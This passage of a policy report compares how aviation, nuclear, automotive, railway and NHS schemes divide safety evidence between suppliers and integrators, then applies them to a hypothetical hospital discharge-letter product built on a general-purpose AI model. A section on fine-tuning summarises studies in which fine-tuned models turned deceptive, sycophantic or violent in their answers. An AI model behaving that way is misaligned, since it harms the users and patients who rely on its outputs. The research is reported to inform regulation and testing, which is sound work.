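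American nuclear plants normally buy safety equipment from suppliers with a nuclear quality programme that meets federal rules. If a plant wants an ordinary commercial product instead, it or another qualified firm must show that the product will perform its safety function, through a procedure called commercial-grade dedication. The firm first identifies the properties on which that function depends, called critical characteristics. It then verifies them by testing the product, surveying the supplier's quality controls, watching the supplier make or test the product, or examining the product's performance record. In practice buyers combine these methods, and regulators have been wary of accepting a good performance record alone. The firm that dedicates the product also takes on the duty to evaluate and report its defects.

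Software makes this harder because a test can measure how fast a pressure sensor responds, but not how carefully someone wrote its program. *Software Certification in Nuclear I&C Components* (2022), a report from the Swedish energy research body Energiforsk, explains that engineers cannot apply some traditional reliability measures to software, so they often concentrate on justifying how the supplier developed it. Plants cannot always avoid the problem by buying equipment without software, because it may no longer be on sale and a bespoke instrument may cost too much.

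Nuclear regulators are also strict about faults shared by every copy of the same software, the weakness that destroyed Ariane 501. An undated document on the website of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists only two methods that the NRC had approved for excluding such failures from consideration: diverse equipment or extensive testing. It does not list a long record without failures.

Dedication supports prediction 1, except that the duty belongs to whichever firm carries out the dedication, which can be a specialist rather than the plant. It supports prediction 3 more strongly, because the buyer's reason for doing the extra work is that the use is critical. However, several of the methods need a supplier willing to let outsiders inspect its records or factory. A maker of pressure sensors might agree to that for a good customer, but it is less obvious why a company with a billion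 users would.

### Devices built on general-purpose models

In its 2023 guidance, the FDA mentions AI only briefly, to explain that recommendations will follow elsewhere. These have been slow to arrive, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the agency's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices does not directly address the use of other companies' foundation models.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The FDA's introductory page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says that the paper does not set or propose policy. The paper asks for comments and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do everything it discusses. An alert from the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026),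 warns that formal policy could be months or years away.

However, the paper keeps the old rule on responsibility. The device manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, and evaluating the foundation model alone is not enough. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), from another law firm, describes a two-part evaluation. The manufacturer would first set the scoring and pass marks, then run the device through benchmark tests. It would then confirm the results under clinical conditions, for instance by having clinicians judge the device's output on real cases or by running it in the background without letting it affect care. The manufacturer would need more evidence for riskier devices.

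Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, considers this ordinary verification and validation under new names. Lenz also notes that pass marks should follow from a specification of what the device must do, but that the paper does not discuss how to write one for a product whose outputs vary. DUST-EXPERT's developers had such a specification, and much of their evidence depended on it.

The paper also asks how a manufacturer can find out, through the contract or by technical means, that a supplier has changed its model. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the options for handling a supplier's changes range from a record in the manufacturer's own quality system to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. The first option would leave nearly everything to the manufacturer. The second could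 be unworkable if the supplier replaces its model before the FDA has decided.

Nobody can yet check these ideas against practice. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. The discharge-letter product might never become a test case in the United States, because some clinical documentation tools may fall outside the FDA's powers over devices, as Hall Render point out. If this product does, the firm could sell it to American hospitals without answering any of the six questions, even though it could just as easily leave the blood thinner out of a letter.

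The FDA has received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and they disagree widely. Organisations of healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices. They argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the tools, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. This position obviously serves the providers' interests, but their argument follows the rule behind the five predictions, that whoever can most easily check a claim should prove it.

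Vendors of off-the-shelf software can already give the FDA confidential details of their development and testing in a device master file, so they don't have to show them to customers. The FDA's discussion paper suggests a similar file for foundation models. A supplier could describe its model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known limitations and ways of failing, its results on healthcare tests and the supplier's commitments about updates. Device makers could then refer to the file in their own applications, with the supplier's permission. The file would not count as approval of the model for any medical use.

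This asks a mass-market supplier for much more than it would owe under prediction 2, although filing would be voluntary. A supplier that earns little from medicine has no strong reason to file, and might prefer not to describe its model's failures to a regulator. The FDA's reviewers could read the file, but the supplier would not have to show it to the device maker. The device maker would then be responsible for a safety argument that relied on evidence it had never seen.

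## What must a supplier hand over when its component is meant for critical use?

Buyers of components for aircraft and trains won't accept a product without safety evidence, which gives their suppliers a reason to hand it over that mass-market vendors don't have. Several industries have therefore written down which part of the safety argument the supplier makes and which part the buyer has to finish. American aviation has an especially detailed scheme, including a way to handle evidence that a supplier wants to keep secret.

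### Credit for aircraft software

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft and their equipment, and it reviews software only as part of them. So a company that sold the same operating system to several makers of flight computers had to submit its records again for each one, or trace them back to an earlier approval and argue that they still applied. *Reusable Software Components* (2004), an FAA advisory circular, gave such companies a way to carry accepted evidence from one customer to the next. The scheme is voluntary, and a company can show in other ways that its software meets the rules. The FAA lists the circular as active, though the circular refers to DO-178B, a 1992 aviation software standard that DO-178C has replaced.

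DO-178B lists many objectives, such as having tests that cover every requirement, and more of them apply to more critical software. For each applicable objective, the component's developer states how much credit it is seeking. Full credit means that the developer's evidence meets the objective, as long as the developer's assumptions hold. Partial credit means that the integrator, aviation's name for the downstream firm, has to add something, and no credit means that the integrator has to do all the work. If the integrator must do anything more, the FAA treats the credit as only partial, even if the developer has explained exactly what to do.

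The developer can set all this out in a table. An invented row for an operating system might look like this:

| Objective | Description | Credit sought | Assumptions | Means of compliance | Remaining activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table A-6, no. 1 | The compiled program meets its high-level requirements | Partial | The integrator uses compiler version 4.1 with the same settings | Test procedures and results, issue 3 | Rerun the 60 hardware-dependent tests, out of 900, on the aircraft's own computer |

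The integrator can skip 840 tests only if the entry under "Assumptions" is true. If it compiles the program with different settings, it gets no credit for this objective. The integrator has to check every assumption in the table, show how the credit applies to its own system and complete whatever the developer left unfinished.

Only the integrator can do some of that work. The developer cannot measure how much memory is left when its operating system runs beside another firm's navigation program, or fly the aircraft to see whether the pilots can read the display. It also probably cannot trace its requirements back to those of the whole system, because it doesn't know them. The FAA therefore warns integrators that a reusable component is unlikely to meet all the objectives. The company applying for certification remains answerable for every objective, including those for which the developer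 has full credit. This is good support for prediction 1, that the firm that assembles the finished system owns its safety case.

### What the developer hands over

The developer supplies much more than a buyer of office software would receive. By default, the package contains the requirements, design description, source code, compiled program, test cases and results, installation instructions, and a description of the component's limitations. The developer must also analyse any behaviour that could cause trouble for a user, such as delays in passing on data or the component's response to hardware failure. A short data sheet summarises the main points.

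Many developers would rather not give their source code to a customer who might become a competitor. The FAA therefore allows escrow, which makes some of the data available to the customer without handing it over. Everyone involved has to agree to this and record it in the certification plans. The regulator can inspect all the data, whatever the contracts say about trade secrets. The customer may also need access if somebody has to modify the component or the system around it. The developer must also preserve the data needed for changes, so that aircraft can keep flying safely if the developer goes out of business.

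Escrow resembles the confidential file on foundation models that the FDA has suggested for medical devices, since in both cases a regulator can read evidence that the buyer cannot. But an aircraft integrator knows from the credit table what the hidden evidence is supposed to prove and under which assumptions. A device maker would need something similar before it could sensibly rely on the confidential file.

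The developer also has to disclose its open problem reports, which describe known, unfixed faults, and an analysis of the faults' possible effects. The integrator then repeats the analysis for its own aircraft, since a clock that drifts by a few milliseconds an hour might be harmless in a cabin display but dangerous in flight controls.

Once the component is in service, integrators report problems to both the developer and the regulator, and the developer keeps a list of everyone who uses the component. Anyone who wants to use it in a later project must first investigate its service record. These steps partly meet one of Thomas's conditions for trusting past use, that somebody detected and recorded every dangerous failure. Buyers of packaged software seldom have such good failure records.

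### Acceptance in one project is not approval in another

The FAA writes an acceptance letter for the component only after certifying or authorising a product that contains it. Later projects can use the same component, within the limits stated in the letter, without another review of its data. However, the letter must emphasise that acceptance in one project is not approval in any other. Each new integrator must work out what the component could do wrong in its own system, and the FAA can review the data again if it has concerns. The letter doesn't cover changed versions of the component, whoever made the change.

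This matches prediction 5 as amended after Ariane 501, that evidence applies to a version of the software in a particular setting. Aviation Today, a trade publication, gives an example that closely resembles the Ariane case. Suppose a developer wrote a graphics library for aircraft that never bank by more than 90 degrees, and now wants to sell it for aircraft that do. The developer would have to describe that limitation. Old software often has many such limitations, which is one reason the FAA did not intend to issue letters for software it had accepted before the scheme began.

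A credit table might have prevented the loss of Ariane 501, whose engineers had knowingly left some variables unprotected. If the table had listed the assumption that horizontal velocity would stay within Ariane 4's range, an integrator could have checked it in an afternoon. A credit table is less useful for assumptions that people don't know they are making.

### Who pays for the first letter?

A few months after the circular came out, Aviation Today found that companies liked the idea but were slow to commit to it. The first letter covered a small program from DVSI that compresses speech in an aircraft radio. An operating system is much harder. The vendor LynuxWorks estimated that one person can work through about 20 lines of code a day at the required level of scrutiny, and the core of an operating system may have 100,000 to 200,000 lines. That is 5,000 to 10,000 working days, or roughly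 23 to 45 years, for one person. LynuxWorks was willing to do the work because it expected to sell the result to many aircraft makers.

The companies that build the equipment had less to gain. A certification manager at Honeywell said that the first applicant has to do extra work that may help a competitor. BAE Systems considered the scheme for the flight controls of the S-92 helicopter and concluded that it would cost more than the traditional approach for that one project. Its director of software engineering said he wouldn't mind going first if he had four or five similar applications. But an engineering manager at Rockwell Collins said that getting approval to reuse software could take more than half the effort of the original certification when a different FAA office handled it, so there was a lot of effort to save.

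All of these people were forecasting, and some were selling something, but their reasoning is easy to follow. Reusable evidence pays when the supplier has many customers in the same dangerous industry, because they share the cost of producing it. Packaged software makes financial sense for the same reason, but the important difference here is that all the customers want the evidence.

### Parts designed before anyone knows their use

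Car makers buy chips, motors and software from suppliers who often start designing before they have a customer. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of cars' electrical and electronic systems, calls a part developed this way a "safety element out of context". The supplier imagines a plausible vehicle, or at least the requirements it would place on the part, and develops the part to meet them. A chip maker might assume that a separate circuit will detect within 10 milliseconds that the chip has stopped responding, and then cut the power. Such conditions are called assumptions of use, and the downstream firm must meet them for the supplier's safety claim to hold. The car maker checks each assumption against the actual vehicle. If one is false, somebody has to change the vehicle or the part, or show that the difference does no harm.

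McDermid and colleagues are sceptical, because the electric motor they found so hard to analyse for every possible installation was this kind of part. Leaving only five yes-or-no choices open gives 32 arrangements to consider. A supplier can avoid covering every installation by assuming, for example, that the motor will drive the rear axle, but each such assumption excludes some customers or leaves them with more analysis to do.

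The objection is therefore strongest for products that suppliers want to sell for every use. A motor maker can rule out half the possible arrangements and still have a business. If the maker of a general-purpose AI model stated a narrow use, it would lose much of what it is selling. If it stated a broad use, nobody could finish the analysis.

In IEC 61508, the general standard whose integrity levels the developers of DUST-EXPERT used, the document that serves the same purpose is the safety manual. For a software component, the manual identifies the component's exact version and the environment it needs, lists its remaining faults, and gives the limits on how other software may connect to it. It also states how much knowledge the supplier expects the integrator to have. The supplier needs evidence for the claims in the manual. An ordinary user manual explains how to get a product to work but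 seldom mentions the conditions under which it becomes unsafe.

Under the European railway signalling standard EN 50129, a supplier can write a safety case for a generic product, such as a computer that controls signals and points. The case ends with safety-related application conditions, for example that maintenance staff must test a certain relay every six months. An organisation that builds the product into a larger system must use its own safety case to address each of these conditions, either by meeting it or by passing it on to the next organisation in the chain.

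The same rule would be useful for the discharge-letter product. Suppose the model's supplier stated that nobody should rely on the model to copy drug doses correctly. The firm could meet this condition by using software to check each dose against the prescribing record. It could also pass the condition on by telling the hospital that doctors must check every dose, and the hospital could pass it on to doctors in a training session. Every organisation would then have followed the rule, but catching errors would depend entirely on a tired doctor at the end of a shift. Somebody has to check whether the last person in the chain can do what the others have assumed. On a railway, that would normally be the job of whoever writes the safety case for the complete installation.

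### Two safety cases in English hospitals

The health service in England requires a safety case from both the manufacturer of a health IT system and the organisation that uses it. Under a standard called DCB0129, the manufacturer identifies how its product could harm patients and explains how it has reduced the risks. Under a companion standard, DCB0160, the hospital or other care organisation does the same for its own use of the product. Each must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in digital safety, to oversee the work. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* dates the standards to 2009 and the current versions to 2018.

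*Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) explains that a manufacturer needs only one safety case for a product, which it can reuse for every customer, while each organisation that deploys the product needs its own. This fits the first two predictions, which imply one safety case for what the product does and another for each place where it is used. Concentric Health, which sells software for recording patients' consent to treatment, supplies a template for the hospital's safety case, written as an addition to the company's own. The template saves the hospital time, but a hospital that only fills in the blanks may not think of a hazard that the company missed.

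Under DCB0129, the manufacturer must give the hospital its safety case report. A product may also have to meet ISO 14971, a different risk management standard, but the NHS AI and Digital Regulations Service notes that makers of medical devices can keep the files they produce under that standard private as long as they tell users about the risks that remain. The service warns that DCB0129 considers only risks to patients, while ISO 14971 also covers risks to users.

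Suppliers come under DCB0129 mainly through their customers. According to NHS Digital's *Applicability of DCB 0129 and DCB 0160*, a health organisation buying a system must ensure that both the system and its manufacturer comply, and the purchase contract may also require this. The legal duty is weaker than this suggests, because health bodies must only "have regard to" the two standards, which roughly means taking them into account and having a good reason to depart from them.

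Compliance is poor. Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations and received figures on 14,747 deployments of digital products. Among the deployments whose safety assurance the organisations could report on, 17.3% had documents for both standards and 70.1% had none. A missing document doesn't prove that a product is dangerous, or even that its manufacturer never wrote a safety case, since the hospital may have failed to ask for it or lost it. But a hospital that cannot find the manufacturer's report could carry out the risk controls listed in it only by chance.

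A follow-up by the same researchers offers some reasons. The BMJ Group reports that nobody routinely monitors or enforces compliance, and that hospital and other NHS trusts have on average 1.3 full-time-equivalent clinical safety officers. The original survey found an average of 107 deployments per trust, so each full-time officer would have about 80 to look after. Many officers have other duties, and some are medical directors or chief nurses with very little time to spare.

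### AI scribes

Hospitals are now applying this pair of standards to generative AI. Ambient scribes are products that listen to a consultation and draft notes or letters from it, usually with a large language model. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells care organisations to make sure the supplier has completed DCB0129, and to ask for its safety case report and its evidence on errors and omissions. The organisation must then write its own safety case, keep a hazard log and monitor the product in use. It should collect and analyse its own monitoring data instead of relying on the manufacturer's. One hazard on NHS England's list is a scribe that records a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis. The supplier has to comply even during a pilot, which can last up to four months.

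NHS England has also had a registry of scribe suppliers since January 2026, where hospitals can find each supplier's evidence. Suppliers certify themselves. NHS England checks only that the entries are complete and does not endorse the products, so an entry provides much less assurance than an FAA acceptance letter.

The safety cases matter more for these products because most of them will fall outside the stricter rules for medical devices. In July 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates devices in Britain, published guidance on scribes and related tools, *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*. One of its examples is very close to the discharge-letter product. It drafts a discharge summary from the patient's record or from transcripts, and a clinician reviews and edits the draft. The MHRA does not consider it a medical device, because its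 purpose is administrative. It would be a device if it recommended treatments. It would also be one if the firm advertised it as improving diagnosis, even if its functions stayed the same.

In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians objects that these tools select what is important enough to go into a summary, which can influence a doctor's decisions whatever purpose the manufacturer states. The college expects responsibility for mistakes to fall more heavily on clinicians and hospitals. NHS England had already warned that the local trust, practice or individual clinician would be liable for using scribes that did not comply with its requirements, as quoted in *NHSE orders trusts to halt 'safety risk' AI projects* (Patient Safety Learning, 2025).

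The college is right that a summary involves judgement. A letter that leaves out a blood thinner can mislead the family doctor as badly as a wrong recommendation. The college's conclusion about oversight is a little too strong, since DCB0129 and DCB0160 apply to the product whether or not it is a device. But few deployments have both safety cases, so the two standards are a weak substitute for a regulator.

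In a 2026 letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, NHS England's chief digital, data and technology officer and the MHRA's chief executive ask health service boards to get contracts that let them audit compliance and manage changes, including updates to the AI model. The firm that sells discharge letters could sign such a contract, but it could keep its promises only if its own contract with the model's supplier gave it enough information and control.

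DCB0129 applies to products that provide electronic information for health and social care. The discharge-letter firm makes such a product, but a company that trains a general-purpose model and sells access to anyone probably doesn't. The firm therefore has to write a safety case for its product without any right to a safety case, a list of assumptions or open problem reports from the supplier of the model that writes the letters.

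NHS England is revising the standards. In 2025 it held 11 focus groups, which all said that the standards should stay mandatory but neglected AI. The public consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. It asked whether the guidance should extend to AI and, more usefully for the firm, whether the standards should also cover integration with other companies' systems and accountability for risks that can pass between systems.

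New legal powers could strengthen the revised versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160. Since July 2025 the law has allowed standards that health bodies must comply with, and since February 2026 it has allowed NHS England to extend that duty directly to IT providers. The current versions don't use these powers, but NHS England says future versions are likely to.

### What makes a supplier take part?

These schemes ask for similar documents and differ mostly in why a supplier would produce them.

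| Scheme | What the supplier provides | What the downstream firm or hospital does | Why the supplier takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA circular | Credit table, limitations, tests, open problem reports | Checks assumptions and completes the objectives | It chooses to, in the hope of later sales |
| ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 | Assumptions of use or a safety manual, with evidence | Checks them against its own design | Its customers work to the standard |
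| EN 50129 | A safety case with application conditions | Meets each condition or passes it on | Railways need the safety case before they can use the product |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | A safety case report and a list of controls passed on | Writes its own safety case | The hospital is supposed to buy only compliant products |

A voluntary scheme gets good evidence from the few developers who join, because they have planned for it from the start, but it gets nothing from the rest. LynuxWorks could justify decades of labour because it wanted aircraft makers as customers. A company with a general-purpose model sells to many kinds of customers, and hospitals in one country are a small part of its market, so it has less reason to do that work for them.

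Contracts can get information from suppliers who wouldn't volunteer it, as British defence projects also found, but usually only from the customer's direct suppliers. The NHS is a big enough customer to make the discharge-letter firm write a safety case, but that firm is too small a customer to get one from the company that trained its model. A legal duty doesn't depend on bargaining power, although the NHS figures suggest that a duty nobody enforces may produce very few documents.

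Prediction 2, that a mass-market supplier owes no safety case for any particular use, holds up reasonably well, since none of these schemes obliges a vendor to support a use it never sold its product for. But the prediction should be limited to suppliers that have not chosen to serve a critical market. A supplier that chooses to serve one can write a component safety case without knowing each customer's design, provided that it states its assumptions and the customers check them. Not knowing the use is therefore a weaker reason for not providing a safety case than it first appears, especially for a model company that advertises to hospitals.

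NHS England could use its registry to give small firms more bargaining power. If it listed only scribes whose makers had obtained a statement of assumptions and known faults from the supplier of the underlying model, every maker using the same model would need the same document. The supplier would have to write it only once for each version, and would lose all these customers at once if it refused.

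## When does changing a model make a firm responsible for it?

If an integrator changes a reusable component without its developer's help, the American aviation regulator, the FAA, makes the integrator responsible for every objective that applies to the component. An integrator who rewrites 50 lines of a 100,000-line operating system is therefore responsible for all 100,000 lines. This is a strong form of prediction 4, that whoever alters a component takes over the duties for it.

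The rule is reasonable partly because an integrator with enough engineers can redo the work from the data the developer has supplied. The FAA also doesn't treat every adjustment as a change to the component. Many components have "settable parameters", which are values set before the program runs, such as a limit on memory. The developer analyses what these parameters do and lists the tests they could affect, and the integrator considers which of those tests to repeat. Unlike editing the code, choosing a setting the developer has analysed leaves most of the evidence intact.

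### What counts as a change to a model?

That line is harder to draw for a language model. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) sort changes by whether they affect the model itself. Running the model on different chips makes no relevant difference if the outputs stay the same. Giving the model better instructions or tools, or using a different method to choose the next word, changes the system around the model. Fine-tuning changes the model, and so does quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory.

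A firm can still change what its product does without changing the model's weights. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) imagines a retailer that uses a control provided by the vendor to lower the cut-off for shortlisting job applicants. This may change the risks even though nobody has changed any code or training data. Schnurr also imagines a hospital where one vendor's routine update to a surgical risk score makes another vendor's alarm system less reliable, because the alarms depend on the score.

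The ranking below is a judgement and runs roughly from the least alteration to the most, though a careless prompt can do more damage than a careful fine-tune.

| What the firm does | Effect on behaviour | How well the firm can know what it altered |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the model to other hardware | None, if the outputs are identical | Well, by comparing outputs |
| Changes a setting | Usually limited | Well, because it can test each value and change it back |
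| Adds instructions, examples or documents | Large on the task, sometimes wider | Fairly well, because it can read and remove every word |
| Connects tools | Wrong outputs can become wrong actions | Fairly well, because it can list the permitted actions |
| Quantises the model | Usually some loss of ability | Partly, because it knows the method but not which abilities suffered |
| Fine-tunes its own copy | From almost none to very broad | Poorly, though it can test versions saved during training |
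| Fine-tunes through the supplier's service | The same | Worst, because it may see neither the weights nor the saved versions |

The FAA's rule fits the last row badly. It is for an integrator who acts without the developer's help, but in that row the supplier runs the training on its own computers with the firm's data.

### What fine-tuning does beyond its task

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary instructions and answers from two widely used collections, Alpaca and Dolly. According to *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026), this harmless material could weaken the models' safety behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies, including this one, for the finding that as few as 100 benign examples can severely damage safety behaviour. A firm that screened such data for harmful text would find nothing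 to remove, so screening would not prevent the damage.

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security holes, and it began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick cash (recounted in Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). A comparison model trained on secure code did not do this. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment. Its measured size depended heavily on the questions. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the team had picked as interesting, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance.

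Those two figures come from *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), which repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. Schreiber and Goldstein trained one copy of each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code, then compared how the copies completed 240 neutral sentences. One sentence began, "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A model trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the same model trained on insecure code wrote about fetching a gun.

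The effect reappeared in GPT-4o. Among the 12 open models, only two showed it in both of their training runs, and both have over 200 billion parameters (weights). It tended to appear late in training. In five of the seven runs where it occurred, Schreiber and Goldstein could have avoided it by stopping training early, after the model had learned at least 90% of the task.

Training on reckless medical advice had worse results. All 12 models became more misaligned on the same test, and stopping training early never prevented this without losing more than a tenth of task performance. This is less surprising than the result for code, because the test and the bad medical advice both concern harm and safety. But seven of the 12 models also became less truthful on a separate test of general questions.

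Domingues and colleagues published the newest measurements in November 2026. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets chosen to cause misbehaviour, and tested eight behaviours, including deception, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. They measured the shift as (*s* − *r*)/(1 − *r*), where *r* is the rate of bad answers before fine-tuning and *s* is the rate afterwards. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means every answer is now bad.

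The average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. When Domingues and colleagues trained models on the same prompts with good answers, the shifts were close to zero. This seems to conflict with the 2023 finding about benign data, but the good answers may have reinforced the behaviour being tested, which ordinary instruction data does not necessarily do.

The two newest models shifted least, which is encouraging, but the fine-tuning method reached only part of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture, which may explain its result. Gemma-4-31B shifted by only 0.079 on average but by 0.425 on deception. Ministral-3-14B also lost nearly seven percentage points of general ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect incompetence. The team trained each combination only once, and neither study includes the leading commercial models of 2026.

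A short test can miss all this. Many researchers still use the eight questions from the original work. On those questions, the models trained on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers, although their average shift towards discrimination was 0.18. Of the pairs of fine-tuned models that scored identically on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports experiments that did produce emergent misalignment, but the effect was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data and may partly reflect quirks of the datasets and tests. This is a good reason to doubt that fine-tuning reliably turns models malicious. However, that sensitivity also makes the effect hard for a firm to predict without testing its fine-tuned model.

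The discharge-letter firm would train on real letters, not reckless advice, so studies of ordinary medical fine-tuning are more relevant. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, compares two medical models with the general models they came from. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger one. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that safety consistently improved in the UltraMedical models but got worse in Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe.

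Tests like these mostly measure how models respond to harmful requests, which a program that drafts discharge letters should seldom receive, so they don't show that fine-tuning would make the letters worse. But they do show that the firm cannot assume the supplier's safety results still hold after fine-tuning, even if all its training data is harmless.

### The one-third threshold

Under the European Union's AI Act, the supplier of a general-purpose model is its "provider" and must document the model, tell downstream firms about its capabilities and limitations, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act also uses "provider" for a firm that sells a finished AI system under its own name. If the discharge-letter firm sold its product in the EU, it would be the system's provider whether or not it changed the model. Changes to high-risk systems come under a separate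 rule in Article 25.

The Act does not specify when a firm that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) says this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Generality is the range of tasks the model can do, and systemic risk is the large-scale harm that the most capable models might cause. The main indication of such a change is that the modification used more than a third as much compute, measured in arithmetic operations, as the original model's training.

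Suppose the supplier trained its model with 10^25 operations, the level above which the Act presumes that a model is among the most capable. A third of that is about 3.3 × 10^24. For many large language models, the Commission accepts this approximation:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of one. Suppose the model has 100 billion parameters and the firm has 20,000 letters, which average 3,000 tokens each when combined with the patients' records. If the firm trains the model on all of this three times, it processes 180 million tokens. That takes about 1.1 × 10^20 operations, or roughly 0.001% of the original compute. The firm would have to do about 31,000 times as much training to reach the threshold.

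The number of parameters is the same in both calculations, so it cancels out, and we only need to compare how much text the supplier and the firm trained on. By the same formula, the supplier used about 17 trillion tokens. The firm would have to train on nearly two billion letters and their records to reach a third of that.

The fine-tunes that made models misbehave could have used even less compute. If Schreiber and Goldstein's 5,400 examples averaged 500 tokens each, training this model on them once would take about 1.6 × 10^18 operations, or around one two-millionth of the threshold.

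A firm that cannot find out or estimate the original compute uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10^25 operations if the model is officially classed as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 otherwise. The discharge-letter firm's compute would be about 1/300 of the lower threshold.

The European Commission concedes that few modifications may currently reach the threshold, which it describes as mainly forward-looking. It argues that such a large modification probably changes the model significantly and uses a lot of new data, which other firms and regulators may need to know about. Its *General FAQ* adds that those who modify a model become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and that the guidelines are not legally binding.

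A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the changes and the new training data. This duty is narrower than the FAA's rule, which makes the integrator responsible for the whole component. If the original model poses systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the modified model's systemic risks.

When a firm fine-tunes another firm's model but stays below the threshold, it is unclear who must update the model's documentation. The law firm Orrick, in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), reads the guidelines as implying that the duty stays with the original provider, who may not know about the change. The guidelines also leave open whether several small modifications count together. The law firm CMS, in *General-purpose AI models*, advises modifiers to record why they fall below the threshold. That is sensible legal advice, but the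 resulting record covers only compute, not whether the model still works.

If Orrick is right, the EU's rules on model documentation contradict prediction 4 for almost every fine-tune. This matters less for safety, because a firm can remain responsible for its finished system without becoming the provider of the model inside it. A regulator could reasonably exempt the discharge-letter firm from writing a copyright policy for the whole model and still expect it to show that its letters are safe. A fine-tune below the threshold may still need new safety evidence, because the threshold is not a safety test.

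### Measuring the change in behaviour

Pacchiardi and colleagues would look at how the model's behaviour has changed. They suggest two direct measures, which can give opposite answers.

The measure they prefer compares a model's capability profiles before and after the modification. Testers estimate how difficult a task the model can handle in each of several broad areas, then add up the differences between the two profiles. This measure suits a regulator who wants to know whether a general-purpose model has broadly become a different one. It would not count a model as new just because it got better at a few specific tasks.

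The other measure compares individual answers. It takes the agreement between the two models, subtracts the agreement that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach by chance, and divides the result by 1 minus that chance agreement. Identical models score 1, and unrelated models score about 0.

For example, suppose that the original model and the fine-tuned one each write 95 good letters out of 100, but the five bad ones are different. They both get the same 90 letters right, so the agreement is 0.90. Chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.9025, if two bad letters never match. The score is (0.90 − 0.9025)/(1 − 0.9025), which is just below zero. The models succeed equally often but fail on different letters, which matters if the firm designed its automatic checks around the original model's mistakes.

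Capability profiles also don't measure a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that these can change while capabilities stay the same, but leave measuring them to future work. Emergent misalignment is such a change, so their preferred measure could miss it, whereas Domingues and colleagues' tests of eight behaviours are designed to detect it.

When errors are rare, the measure that Domingues and colleagues use can make a large relative increase in them look negligible. If serious omissions rose from 4% of letters to 6%, the shift would be only 0.02/0.96, or about 0.02, even though the number of letters with a serious omission would have risen by half. In 10,000 letters, family doctors would be missing something important about 200 more patients. The firm should look at the ratio of the two error rates as well as the shift.

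Compute is only a proxy for these measures, and Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that linking it to behaviour requires experiments. The same amount of compute produces different results with different fine-tuning methods, and removing a skill from a model is much easier than adding one. Quantisation can change a model without further training, so a threshold based on training compute cannot detect it. Pacchiardi and colleagues do not set a threshold for behaviour either, because they consider that a policy choice.

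Compute still has practical advantages. A firm can calculate it before training, but can measure behaviour only afterwards, using tests that cost money and that people may dispute. That makes compute a defensible way to decide who files documents with a regulator. But a firm making a safety case has to test the product anyway, so it gains little from using compute, whose main advantage is avoiding those tests.

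### Dividing the duty

The strongest reason to put the duty on the firm that modifies a model is still that it knows what it changed. It chose the data, decided when the result was good enough, and can compare the model before and after. The supplier of a popular model cannot examine thousands of customers' fine-tunes for uses it knows little about. If the supplier were responsible for all of them, it would probably stop offering fine-tuning or allow only trivial kinds.

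Firms that fine-tune can fairly reply that, unlike an aviation integrator, they usually have neither the data behind the original product nor the supplier's internal safety tests, so they cannot check most of what they have inherited. The supplier also chose to offer fine-tuning, earns money from it and decides which controls customers get.

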